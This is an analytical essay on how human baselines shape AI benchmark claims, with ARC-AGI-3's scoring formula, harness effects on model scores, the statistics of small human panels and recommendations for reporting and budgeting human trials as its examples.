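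A level's weight also depends on how many levels the game has. The public games have between six and ten, so the last level is worth 29% of the score in the shortest games and 18% in the longest.

The game score is capped by levels completed, so bonuses cannot make up for missing levels. An agent that finishes four of five levels at the 1.15 maximum would score 77% without the cap, but scores 67% with it. *OPINE-World* includes the cap in its formula but apparently does not apply it in one of its tables, which lists 54.8% for a run that completed four of the six levels in cn04. The maximum for four levels is 47.6%, and 54.8% is 1.15 times that.

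### Stopping at five times the human count

To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has taken five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level. An agent that needed more actions than that would score less than 4% on the level, because the formula squares the ratio of human to agent actions, and (1/5)² is 0.04. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the cutoff has a negligible effect on reported scores.

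The bound is correct for the level itself, but the limit can have a much larger effect on the game score because an agent that runs out of actions on one level never reaches the next. Suppose our agent takes 5 actions on level 1, would need 101 on level 2, and would then match the human baseline of 60 on level 3. It would score 70% without the limit, but the limit stops it after 100 actions on level 2, so it scores 17%.

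The limit has a smaller effect on the last level. If our agent kept its original counts on the first two levels but needed 301 actions on the third, it would score 54.5% without the limit and 50% with it. Of the 4.5 points lost, 2 come from the third level's own score and 2.5 from the level 1 bonus, which doesn't count until the agent completes more levels.

The limit is harmless for an agent that would have failed the later levels anyway, which was probably usual at launch. It could seriously underestimate an agent that explores at length on an early level and then plays efficiently. Letting a few stopped runs continue would show how often this happens.

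How harsh a squared score can be also depends on when a run must stop. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) adapted RHAE for a set of mazes by using 70% of each maze's step limit as the reference. An agent that solves a maze on the last allowed step has a ratio of 0.7 and scores 49%, the lowest possible score for a solved maze. Under ARC Prize's limit, the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. The paper describes its reference as a pragmatic threshold, not a calibrated human baseline, so its scores aren't comparable with those on ARC-AGI-3, even though the formula looks almost the same.

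### Success weighted by Path Length

*ARC-AGI-3* names Success weighted by Path Length (SPL) as the inspiration for its formula. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) proposed this measure for robot navigation in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*. It is

SPL = (1/N) × Σ S × l / max(p, l)

where N is the number of attempts, S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, l is the length of the shortest path to the goal and p is the length of the path the robot took. A robot that travels 20 metres to a goal 8 metres away gets 0.4 for that attempt. One that never arrives gets zero.

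Like RHAE, SPL combines success and efficiency in one number. But its reference is the shortest path instead of a human action count, so it needs no bonus or cap for beating the reference. SPL also doesn't square the ratio or give later attempts more weight.

The shortest path is a hard standard to meet when the robot doesn't know where the goal is. Anderson and colleagues expected an SPL of about 0.5 to be a good result in a complex, unfamiliar building.

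People don't score close to 1 either. In *Habitat-Web* (Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues, 2022), people controlled a virtual robot through a web browser and searched houses for objects such as a chair. They found the object in roughly 90% of attempts, but their SPL was about 0.4. Dividing 0.4 by 0.9 gives about 0.44, so in successful attempts the shortest path was on average less than half as long as the one they took. Most of the difference probably comes from searching rooms that didn't contain the object.

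Squaring the ratio would make these scores much lower. If every successful search had a ratio of 0.44, the operators' score would fall from about 40% to 18%, although they nearly always found the object. The typical newcomer to the heating panel, who took 40 actions when the optimal number was 12, would score 9% instead of 30%.

If the reference were the optimal action count, a squared ratio would give very low scores to competent people because they had to explore. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this by comparing agents with a person who also had to explore. It then needs to cap the score, because an agent can use fewer actions than that person, down to the length of the optimal path.

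## How far do claims of human-level efficiency depend on the baseline?

An agent can be far ahead of one human baseline and far behind another, so "human-level" means little without a named baseline. AI researchers had this debate about Atari games years before ARC-AGI-3.

### One games tester or the world record?

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a program called DQN on 49 games for the Atari 2600 console. They reported each result as a human-normalized score:

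(agent's points − random player's points) ÷ (person's points − random player's points)

A score of 0% matches random play, and 100% matches a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours and then played about 20 episodes of up to five minutes each. DQN scored more than 75% on 29 of the 49 games, and Mnih and colleagues called its performance comparable to the tester's.

In Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball, random play earned 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN's gain over random play was therefore 1,327% of the tester's. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) proposed using the human world record as the baseline instead. The Breakout record is 864 points, which would reduce DQN's score to 46%. They argued that earlier claims of superhuman play might be wrong, because the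 leading agents were still far below the record in most games.

In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the tester's score in all 57 games of the standard set. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan et al., 2023) reported an average human-normalized score of more than 10,000%, but its agent beat the world record in only 24 of those games. Both baselines are defensible. The tester was one person with an afternoon's practice, while a record is the best of a huge number of attempts by devoted players.

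Neither reference accounts for how much the agent practised. DQN had about 38 days of play on each game, compared with the tester's two hours. In 2021, an agent called EfficientZero slightly exceeded the tester's score on the median game of a 26-game set after two hours of play per game. Agents matched a person's score about six years before they did so with a person's amount of practice.

### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

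ARC-AGI-3 counts actions from an agent's first contact with a game, so 38 days of practice on the same game would be included in the count. In March 2026, The Decoder reported scores between 0.00% and 0.37% for four leading models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, the next releases.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and then Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above the human level.

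Later that month, OpenAI reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages from long histories. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the histories raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private games, a harder set that ARC Prize uses for its official leaderboard. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games but 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the comparison doesn't establish which model was ahead.

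NVIDIA's (2026) August claim that its agent system AVO raised Opus 5 from a 30% baseline to 100% has the same weakness. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) lists the 100% as a self-reported result on the public games, whereas the 30% matches Opus 5's official score on the harder set.

In September, ARC Prize began reporting results from two harnesses side by side. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table combines ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6 Astra, newer models' scores from its *Results*, and the year-end results it released in December, as reported by the news site Paktechstan.

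| Model | Release or test date | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

(*Results* doesn't name the harness for Fable 5.2's higher score, but it is presumably the Provider Adapter.)

Fable 5.2 leads in one column and GPT-6.2 Astra in the other. The harness affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. The model scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort.

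Of the 15 models that *Results* has listed with an ARC-AGI-3 score since the start of September, seven scored above 70%, seven scored below 11%, and one fell in between. The gap is partly due to the scoring formula, which squares the efficiency ratio and gives no credit for levels an agent never reaches.

### Why "100% solvable" isn't a human score of 100%

*ARC-AGI-3* contrasts people, who "can solve 100% of the environments", with AI systems that score below 1%. The 100% means that at least two people finished each game, while the AI figure is an average score that includes failures and wasted actions. The average person would score well below 100% if scored the same way as the agents.

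OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A forum critic had earlier estimated an average of 40% to 80% by reading values off the published charts with an AI model's help.

In the earlier calculation for five public games, people could average at most 67%, even with perfect play on every completed level. Extending the calculation to all 25 games in ARC Prize's table lowers the limit to about 64%, assuming players outside the listed top ten got as far as the table allows. The top of the critic's range is therefore impossible for these games, but OpenAI's 48% is plausible. The average on the private games is probably lower, because ARC Prize made them harder for people too.

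GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games is about four fifths of the average tester's score, but little more than a third of human performance if 100% is taken as the human level. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness is above the average tester's score, even though the model played the harder games. Against a 100% baseline, the same run would fall well short of human performance.

The same correction barely changes the gap at launch. Models that scored less than 0.5% were still at about one-hundredth of the average tester's score.

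A score of 99.9% is strong evidence that an AI can solve what people solve. GPT-6 Astra had to complete practically every level of 55 games to score that high, while participants finished 42% of their plays on the easier public games. But ARC Prize chose games that people can finish, so the benchmark could not have revealed any kind of game that AI solves and people don't. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is a general intelligence.

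### Fewer actions than which person?

ARC Prize's efficiency figures for GPT-6 Astra come from the maximum-effort run in the Provider Adapter, which scored 98.6%, not from the high-effort run that scored 99.9%. In that run, the model used fewer actions than the median completer on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A typical completer would use fewer actions than the median on only about half of the levels, so this is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra needs fewer actions than they do. The baseline excludes people who gave up, so the model's advantage over a typical participant is probably larger.

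An agent that takes 51.7% fewer actions than the upper median does not necessarily beat the best first-time player. In the earlier example of ten people with a moderate spread in ability, the upper median was 106 actions, so such an agent would need about 51.

| Human reference | Actions | Agent's 51 actions in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Upper median of ten | 106 | 52% fewer |
| Second-best of ten | 61 | 16% fewer |
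| Best of ten | 46 | 11% more |
| Best of 54 | 32 | 59% more |

This agent would still pass the second-best standard that ARC Prize used until April, but not a "best human" standard. The real comparison could go either way, because the spread in the example is an assumption and GPT-6 Astra's advantage varies between levels. ARC Prize's published results don't compare GPT-6 Astra with the best first-run playthrough, which combines the fewest actions anyone needed on each level. A more natural test of the claim would use the fewest total actions any one person took to finish each game.

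The benchmark score is capped, so it can't show how far an agent's efficiency exceeds the human baseline. An agent that matched the median completer on every level would score 100%, higher than the 98.6% of a run that used about half as many actions. Near the top of the scale, differences between scores mostly reflect a few slow or unfinished levels. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% could therefore mean that it roughly matched the median completer or that it played close to the optimal path.

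The human baseline can also differ between benchmarks within a single paper. Han and colleagues compare their agent with the upper-median completer on ARC-AGI-3 and with the median score of all players on AI GameStore. For a set of visual puzzles, they use the average accuracy of 16 adults with university degrees, which was 92.3%. Only the ARC-AGI-3 baseline excludes people who failed.

### Does it learn as efficiently as people?

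ARC Prize writes that GPT-6 Astra "matched and surpassed human parity" by ARC-AGI-3's measure of action efficiency. The claim is limited to that measure, which reflects how much experience of a new game the model needed. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra did better than the median person who completed the game.

The claim that an agent "learns as efficiently as people" is broader, because it also depends on what each learner knew beforehand. DQN started with almost no knowledge and needed weeks of play. GPT-6 Astra needed very little play, but it started with what it had learned in training, which may have included many puzzle games. Chollet's definition of intelligence divides by both prior knowledge and experience, but an action count leaves out prior knowledge.

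The official leaderboard is meant for systems not specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize can't inspect a company's training data to check. The action counts therefore support a claim about adapting to a new game, but they don't show how much that adaptation depended on earlier learning.

### Were the conditions equal?

People remember what they were thinking a minute ago. In the harness that OpenAI examined, GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also kept only the latest 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the model could see about 40 frames at most, while the human baseline for a public game averages about 685 actions.

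The standard harness makes sense for comparing models from different companies under one set of rules. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, because it gives the model something closer to ordinary memory. Chollet, quoted by The Decoder, acknowledges that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

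Chollet's objection to harnesses is stronger when their designers build in strategies for the games. People manage without such help, and a good result may reflect the designers' intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but left it at 0.0% on bp35. The paper takes this as evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. The Decoder also describes tr87 as a known environment, but tr87 isn't among the three games that the paper says the researchers worked from. If that list is complete, the harness carried over to one unseen game but not to another.

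People saw coloured shapes on a screen, while OpenAI's models received each frame as text. Banwait tested how much this difference matters by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in four forms.

| What the model received | Actions |
|---|---|
| The grid as numbers | 200–300, without finishing |
| A picture | 12–24 |
| A picture and a description of its structure | 12 |
| The same, with the ability to run code | 6 |

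The human baseline is about 10 actions, so the same model ranged from failing the level to using fewer actions than the median person who completed it. This was a single trial on one easy level, so the exact counts mean little. The result still weakens ARC Prize's statement that people and AI received identical information, because the same information can be much harder to use in one form than another.

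The human participants had neither notes nor code. Notes partly substitute for human memory, but code gives an agent much more than that. GPT-6 Astra's 96% figure was not measured in the harness that let it run its own code, so running code can't explain that result.

Participants had 30 minutes, so one who thought for two minutes before every move would have made about 15 moves. GPT-6 Astra could reason between moves without penalty. The study didn't include a group of participants with paper, unlimited time and a reward for using few actions, so we can't tell how much of the model's 51.7% advantage comes from the test conditions.

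### A good ratio on the levels that count

Leaving out an agent's failures can change how well it appears to perform. Banwait's own agent, SARBLOH, took a median of 0.77 times as many actions as the human baseline in a run on the public games on 23 October 2026. Banwait describes this as "super-human action efficiency", but the median covers only the 143 of 183 levels that SARBLOH completed. Its overall score was 59.4%.

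SARBLOH matched or beat the human baseline on about 94 levels, which is 66% of the levels it completed but only 51% of all 183. If we rank the 40 unfinished levels as worse than any finished one, the median ratio rises from 0.77 to just under 1. SARBLOH then appears to use about as many actions as the median human completer on a typical level, instead of 23% fewer.

Banwait also breaks down the 40.6 points that separate the score from 100%.

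| Reason for the loss | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Levels the agent never reached | 20.1 |
| Levels it tried but didn't complete | 9.2 |
| Extra actions on completed levels | 11.3 |

The median ratio of 0.77 therefore leaves out nearly three quarters of the loss. In the game vc33, the agent declared a level unsolvable after 739 actions and then took another 1,240. None of those actions affect the ratio, because the agent never completed the level. An agent that quit such a level early would have the same ratio as one that wasted thousands of actions on it, if they did equally well on other levels.

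The human baseline and the agent's median both leave out failures, but the omissions don't cancel out because the two figures cover different levels. The baseline covers all 183 levels because someone finished each one, while the median covers only the levels the agent finished, which were probably the easier ones for it.

A second run four days later completed fewer levels (138) but had a better median ratio (0.68) and a higher score (63.5%). Banwait also reports a "peak" average of 72.5%, which uses the best score on each game from several runs. This is another way of leaving out bad results, and it is a poor comparison with people who had one attempt.

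Even the single-run scores of 59.4% and 63.5% are above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester on the same public games. SARBLOH can therefore be better than the average participant overall and more efficient than the median completer where it succeeds, while failing more than a fifth of the levels. SARBLOH's best score was 16.53% on the hidden games of the official competition, which allows nine hours on one processor. The private games are harder and the time limit may have ended some of them early, but the public-game ratio of 0.77 did not indicate that the score would be so low.

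## How many participants are needed, and what should be reported?

Even a well-chosen human baseline is an estimate, and most benchmarks base it on very few people. When ten people complete a task, their median action count can easily be 20% away from the median of a much larger group. That is precise enough to show that an agent needs three times as many actions as a person, but not to show which is more efficient when their counts are close.

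### How far off can the median of ten people be?

If ten people complete a level, the range from the 2nd to the 9th of their action counts, in ascending order, has a 97.9% chance of covering the true median, which is the median for everyone capable of completing that level. The range misses the true median only if at least nine of the ten counts fall on the same side of it. Each count has an even chance of falling below the true median, so the probability of a miss is 22 in 1,024. Ialongo (2018) describes this method in *Confidence interval for quantiles and percentiles*, and it works whatever the shape of the distribution.

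| Completers | Range of counts | How often it covers the true median |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lowest to highest | 50% |
| 3 | Lowest to highest | 75% |
| 5 | Lowest to highest | 93.8% |
| 6 | Lowest to highest | 96.9% |
| 10 | 3rd to 8th | 89% |
| 10 | 2nd to 9th | 97.9% |

In the earlier example of a level that takes the typical person 100 actions, the 2nd and 9th of ten counts would typically be 61 and 165. An agent that takes 100 actions would have an efficiency ratio of 0.61 at one end of this range and 1.65 at the other.

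Many real baselines are less certain than that. In 13 of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, five or fewer people completed the last level, so even an interval from their lowest to their highest action count falls short of the usual 95% confidence level.

The 50% for two completers is the method's success rate over many uses. It can be a poor guide to a particular pair, as *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* shows with an example of locating a hatch from two bubbles. If the bubbles are far enough apart, the hatch must lie between them. Conversely, two completers who took 40 and 44 actions may have similar counts by chance, so we should be less than 50% confident that the true median is between them.

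The upper-median rule also adds a small bias because, with two completers, it uses the slower one, who would typically need 133 actions in our example. An ordinary median or a geometric mean avoids this bias.

In the example, a median from ten completers has a typical error of about 20%. Halving that to 10% takes about 40, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of completers. The geometric mean needs about 25 for the same precision, provided the counts are log-normal.

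### What a wrong baseline does to the scores

Every agent's score on a task uses the same baseline, so an error in the baseline moves every score in the same direction. Suppose the true typical action count is 100, but one panel gives a baseline of 80 and another gives 120. Under ARC-AGI-3's level score, which squares the ratio of baseline actions to agent actions and caps the result at 115%, two agents would score as follows.

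| Agent's actions | Score with the true baseline | With a baseline of 80 | With a baseline of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 64% | 115% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% | 36% |

The first agent beats the second with either panel, but whether it beats a person depends on which panel ARC Prize happened to recruit. Testing more agents wouldn't reveal this problem.

Testing on more tasks helps because some baselines will be too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. If each of 50 baselines has an independent error of 20%, the error in their average is only about 3%. Errors in the scores cancel less well. The first agent's two scores in the table average 89.5%, about ten points below its true score, because the cap removes most of the gain from the high baseline.

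Averaging over more tasks does not reduce a bias that all the tasks share. If participants use 10% fewer actions on every task because they know the format, the average will be 10% too low whether there are 50 tasks or 5,000.

In a January 2026 note on the limits of its time horizons, METR reports that adding independent noise to the human completion times had minimal impact on its main results, chiefly the long-run trend. But other reasonable conventions for measuring human time could shift the horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. For instance, using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise the average human time by about 25%, while timing top engineers instead of METR's participants would give shorter times.

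Random noise matters more for a model near the top of the scale, where the recorded task lengths tend to be too high. In March, METR added extra noise, measured its effect and extrapolated back to zero noise. The result suggested that noise had inflated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, and that removing it might lower the estimate by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain. Picking out the levels on which an agent looks most efficient introduces the same bias, because many of those levels will have baselines that are too high by chance.

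*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding participants helps little when the protocol is the problem. The study collected 35,136 answers to questions about images from 153 people. Accuracy was 66.9% when participants saw each image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and had no time limit on the image. The 95% interval for this 14-point difference is 12.5 to 15.6, so sampling error is a minor concern. Thirteen of the 20 AI models tested beat people under the first protocol, but only six did under the second.

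These are accuracy scores, but nothing suggests that action counts are less sensitive to time limits and instructions. The most direct way to check for a shared bias is to have someone else recruit a second panel in a different way. The think-aloud recordings by Liu and colleagues could partly serve this purpose for the public ARC-AGI-3 games, although they include only successful games.

### More people or more tasks?

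The answer depends on where the uncertainty comes from. For an agent's average efficiency ratio, a reasonable approximation is

error² = A²/tasks + B²/people + C²/attempts

where A measures how much the agent's true ratio varies between tasks, B how much people differ in overall efficiency, and C the remaining variation between attempts. Suppose A is 0.6, B is 0.3 and C is 0.4 on a logarithmic scale. (B and C together give the spread of 0.5 in the earlier example.) The table compares two ways to test 50 tasks.

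| Human study | Typical error | With twice as many tasks | With twice as many people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 people, about nine tasks each | 10% | 7% | 9% |
| 4 people, all 50 tasks each | 17% | 16% | 14% |

In the first study, which resembles ARC Prize's, adding tasks helps more than adding participants. In the second, which is closer to a benchmark with a few annotators, the same four people's habits affect every task, so recruiting four more people helps more than writing 50 more tasks.

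PlayerBench, a benchmark of video-game tasks, is an extreme example of covering many tasks with few human attempts at each. *Game2Player* (2026) reports that 15 people made 302 attempts at its 287 tasks, or about one attempt per task. That is enough to estimate a rough overall success rate (51.8%), but not to set a baseline for any single task. One person made 67 of the attempts, so the data contain much less information than attempts by 302 different people would.

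Research on human ratings supports collecting more ratings per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated tests of whether one AI model matches people's judgments, such as how offensive a post is, better than another. Five to ten ratings per item were often too few. On a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item for fewer items could give more reproducible results. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset when the simulation tracked individual raters across items.

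These numbers don't transfer directly to action counts. Homan and colleagues measure each model's distance from the average human rating of an item, so noise in that average can hide a small difference between models. But the same caution applies to any score that uses each task's baseline in a complicated way, such as by squaring and capping it. The formula above assumes a simple average.

Each task needs enough people to show whether it is solvable and roughly how many actions it takes, even when adding tasks would reduce the overall error most. About ten attempts per task is a sensible minimum for tasks that most people finish.

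### Resampling people and tasks

A bootstrap puts an interval around a score without a formula for the error. It treats the people and tasks in the study as a stand-in for the whole population and draws new samples from them. For 56 people and 50 tasks, it works like this:

1. Draw 56 people at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Draw 50 tasks in the same way.
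3. For each task drawn, collect the attempts by the people drawn. An attempt by someone who was drawn twice counts twice.
4. Recalculate the human baselines and then the agent's score.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores is the interval.

If the agent has several runs, the analyst should resample those too. An analyst who wants to draw conclusions about only these 50 tasks should skip step 2. Skipping it usually narrows the interval.

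Drawing whole people matters because someone who wastes actions on one task may well waste them on others. In *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007), Art B. Owen shows that resampling the rows and columns of such a table separately gives reasonable results even when the table has many gaps, as it does when each person attempts only nine of 50 tasks. The method somewhat overstates the uncertainty, but *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) cites a proof that no resampling method is exactly right for such data, so a slightly cautious one is a good choice.

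Very small groups remain a problem. If only two participants complete a task, about 13% of the resamples will include neither of them and so give no baseline for that task. The analyst should report how often this happens instead of dropping those resamples without mention. Ialongo found that the bootstrap worked well for the median of skewed data, but the smallest simulated samples had 20 observations.

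Published confidence intervals often omit uncertainty in the human baseline. For its intervals, METR resamples task families, tasks and the agent's attempts, but not the human times. ARC Prize's table of GPT-6 Astra results gives scores to a tenth of a percentage point without intervals.

### What to report

Many benchmark papers omit even the number of participants. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about images. About half had no human baseline, and another 27.7% gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit.

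In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation to recommend how to design, carry out and report human baselines. They turned the recommendations into a checklist and applied it to 115 published baselines from the wider field. They conclude in their lay summary that most comparisons between people and AI "aren't very trustworthy". For example, some studies have too few people, and in others people and AI are really doing different tasks.

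Human baselines for action counts can have two problems. The median may come from only two people who completed the task. The human and agent counts may also not be comparable, either because the agent can run code and the person can't, or because one model call counts as a single step but contains four clicks.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Its reporting requirements include the following details about a baseline, which are also useful here.

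| Requirement | What it means for an action count |
|---|---|
| The human sample and how the researchers recruited it | People and completers per task, and their experience with similar software or games |
| Human performance statistics | The median, its interval and the completion rate |
| Differences from the AI test | Notes, code, thinking time, and whether each side saw pictures or text |
| How the researchers elicited human performance | Pay, instructions, and any reward for using few actions |
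| If there is no human baseline, the reason and an alternative | An optimal or reference path, labelled as such |

Reports on interactive tasks need six more items, which matter less for question-answering tests. The first is the unit used to count actions, including how to count typing, scrolling and batches of actions.

The second is what happens to the action count after a reset. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that when an agent resets in ARC-AGI-3, the current level restarts and the reset counts as an action. The human count needs the same rule, or a person who starts again will look more efficient than an agent that does the same thing.

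Reports should also give the time limits, how many people reached them, and participants' prior exposure, including how many similar tasks they had done earlier in the session. The PlayerBench trial handled repeats by scoring only each person's first attempt at a task.

Researchers should include failed attempts in the data, with the number of actions taken and the reason for stopping. Finally, they should publish full replays where they can, so that other people can recalculate a baseline under a different rule without recruiting anyone. ARC Prize, for example, needed the action counts of everyone who finished when it changed its baseline from the second-best player to the median.

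### A plan for 50 tasks, and its cost

Researchers often object that human trials cost too much. METR calls both writing tasks and timing people on them "super expensive" and says it did the least work needed for a robust result. This objection is much weaker for short tasks that anyone can attempt.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 unfamiliar tasks that take about ten minutes each. Once the tasks are final, the researchers recruit 56 people who have never seen them. Each person attempts nine tasks in a 90-minute session, which gives ten first attempts per task. The researchers vary the order so that every task comes early in some sessions and late in others.

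For ten of the tasks, everyone who makes a first attempt also makes a warm attempt. These repeats come at the end of the session so that they don't give people extra practice before their other first attempts. They show how much of the action count on a first attempt goes to learning the task.

The table applies ARC Prize's rates of about $12.78 per attempted game and $5 per completed game. It assumes that 42% of first attempts succeed, as in the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

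| Item | Attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts | 500 | $6,390 |
| Warm repeats on ten tasks | 100 | $1,278 |
| Bonuses for first attempts | | $1,050 |
| Total | 600 | $8,718 |

ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each. The human trial would cost about half as much as the cheapest run, and researchers could reuse its results for every later model.

The real cost would be higher. If each of the 486 participants in *ARC-AGI-3* was paid $115 for one session, the fees came to about $56,000, or $19 per recorded attempt. Most of the candidate games never entered the benchmark, so the fees were roughly $410 for each of the 135 games that did. At that rate, 50 finished tasks would cost about $21,000, plus staff and a venue. This is still close to the price of one run of a leading model.

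Ten attempts per task may not be enough. At a 42% success rate, only about four participants complete the task, and the range of their action counts contains the true median 87.5% of the time. The researchers could keep adding newcomers until six people have completed each task, which would take about 14 attempts for an average task but about 42 for one as hard as bp35. For tasks that hard, it is more sensible to stop at perhaps 20 attempts and report a wide interval.

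A lower bound on the number of actions is an easy way to check the results. For routine tasks, an analyst can write an error-free sequence of the kind used in GOMS models. For games, a search program can look for the shortest solution. If a person's count is below a proven minimum, there is an error in the recording, the counting rule or the version of the task. If the count is below that of the best known solution, but that solution has not been proven shortest, the person may have found a better one.

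The bound can also help identify suspiciously high baselines. *Tycho* (2026), a paper on an ARC-AGI-3 agent, compares the agent's runs on 25 games with the best known routes. Its figures imply that these routes total about 5,500 actions. The official human baseline for the 25 public games is 17,135, about three times as many. If most tasks in a new benchmark had ratios near three but one had a ratio of 12, the researchers should watch that task's replays to see whether a confusing control was the cause.

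### When the tasks need experts

This plan depends on short tasks and participants who need no special training. If a task takes an engineer eight hours at $100 an hour, ten attempts cost $8,000. At that rate, fifty tasks would cost $400,000.

Using three experts per task reduces the cost to $120,000 but makes each baseline less reliable. Given the spread METR finds in completion times, the geometric mean of three attempts would usually be within a factor of 1.8 of a task's true length, compared with 1.4 for ten attempts. Action counts may vary less than time, so a pilot with ten experts on a few tasks would help determine how many experts the remaining tasks need. It is also better for many experts to do a few tasks each than for the same three to do them all.

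Researchers have to define "expert" more carefully than "newcomer". They should report how often participants have used the particular software and whether they have done the same kind of task in it. For a baseline of routine use, the warm attempt or the regular user's count becomes the main result, with the first attempt as a supplement.

Experts' dependence on AI is a newer difficulty. *cyborg evals*, a post on LessWrong, argues that engineers who are used to AI assistance are now slower without it than engineers were before such tools existed. Its example is a task that took people 8 hours in 2024 and now takes them 20. It also quotes METR's report that 30% to 50% of surveyed developers held back some tasks from a study because they didn't want to do them without AI.

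An old baseline and a new one could differ even if the task and job title are the same. Allowing AI assistance would make the conditions more realistic, but the human action count would then partly measure another AI system. Researchers should at least record which tools participants normally use and which the trial allowed. They could also collect baselines with and without AI for a small subset of tasks.
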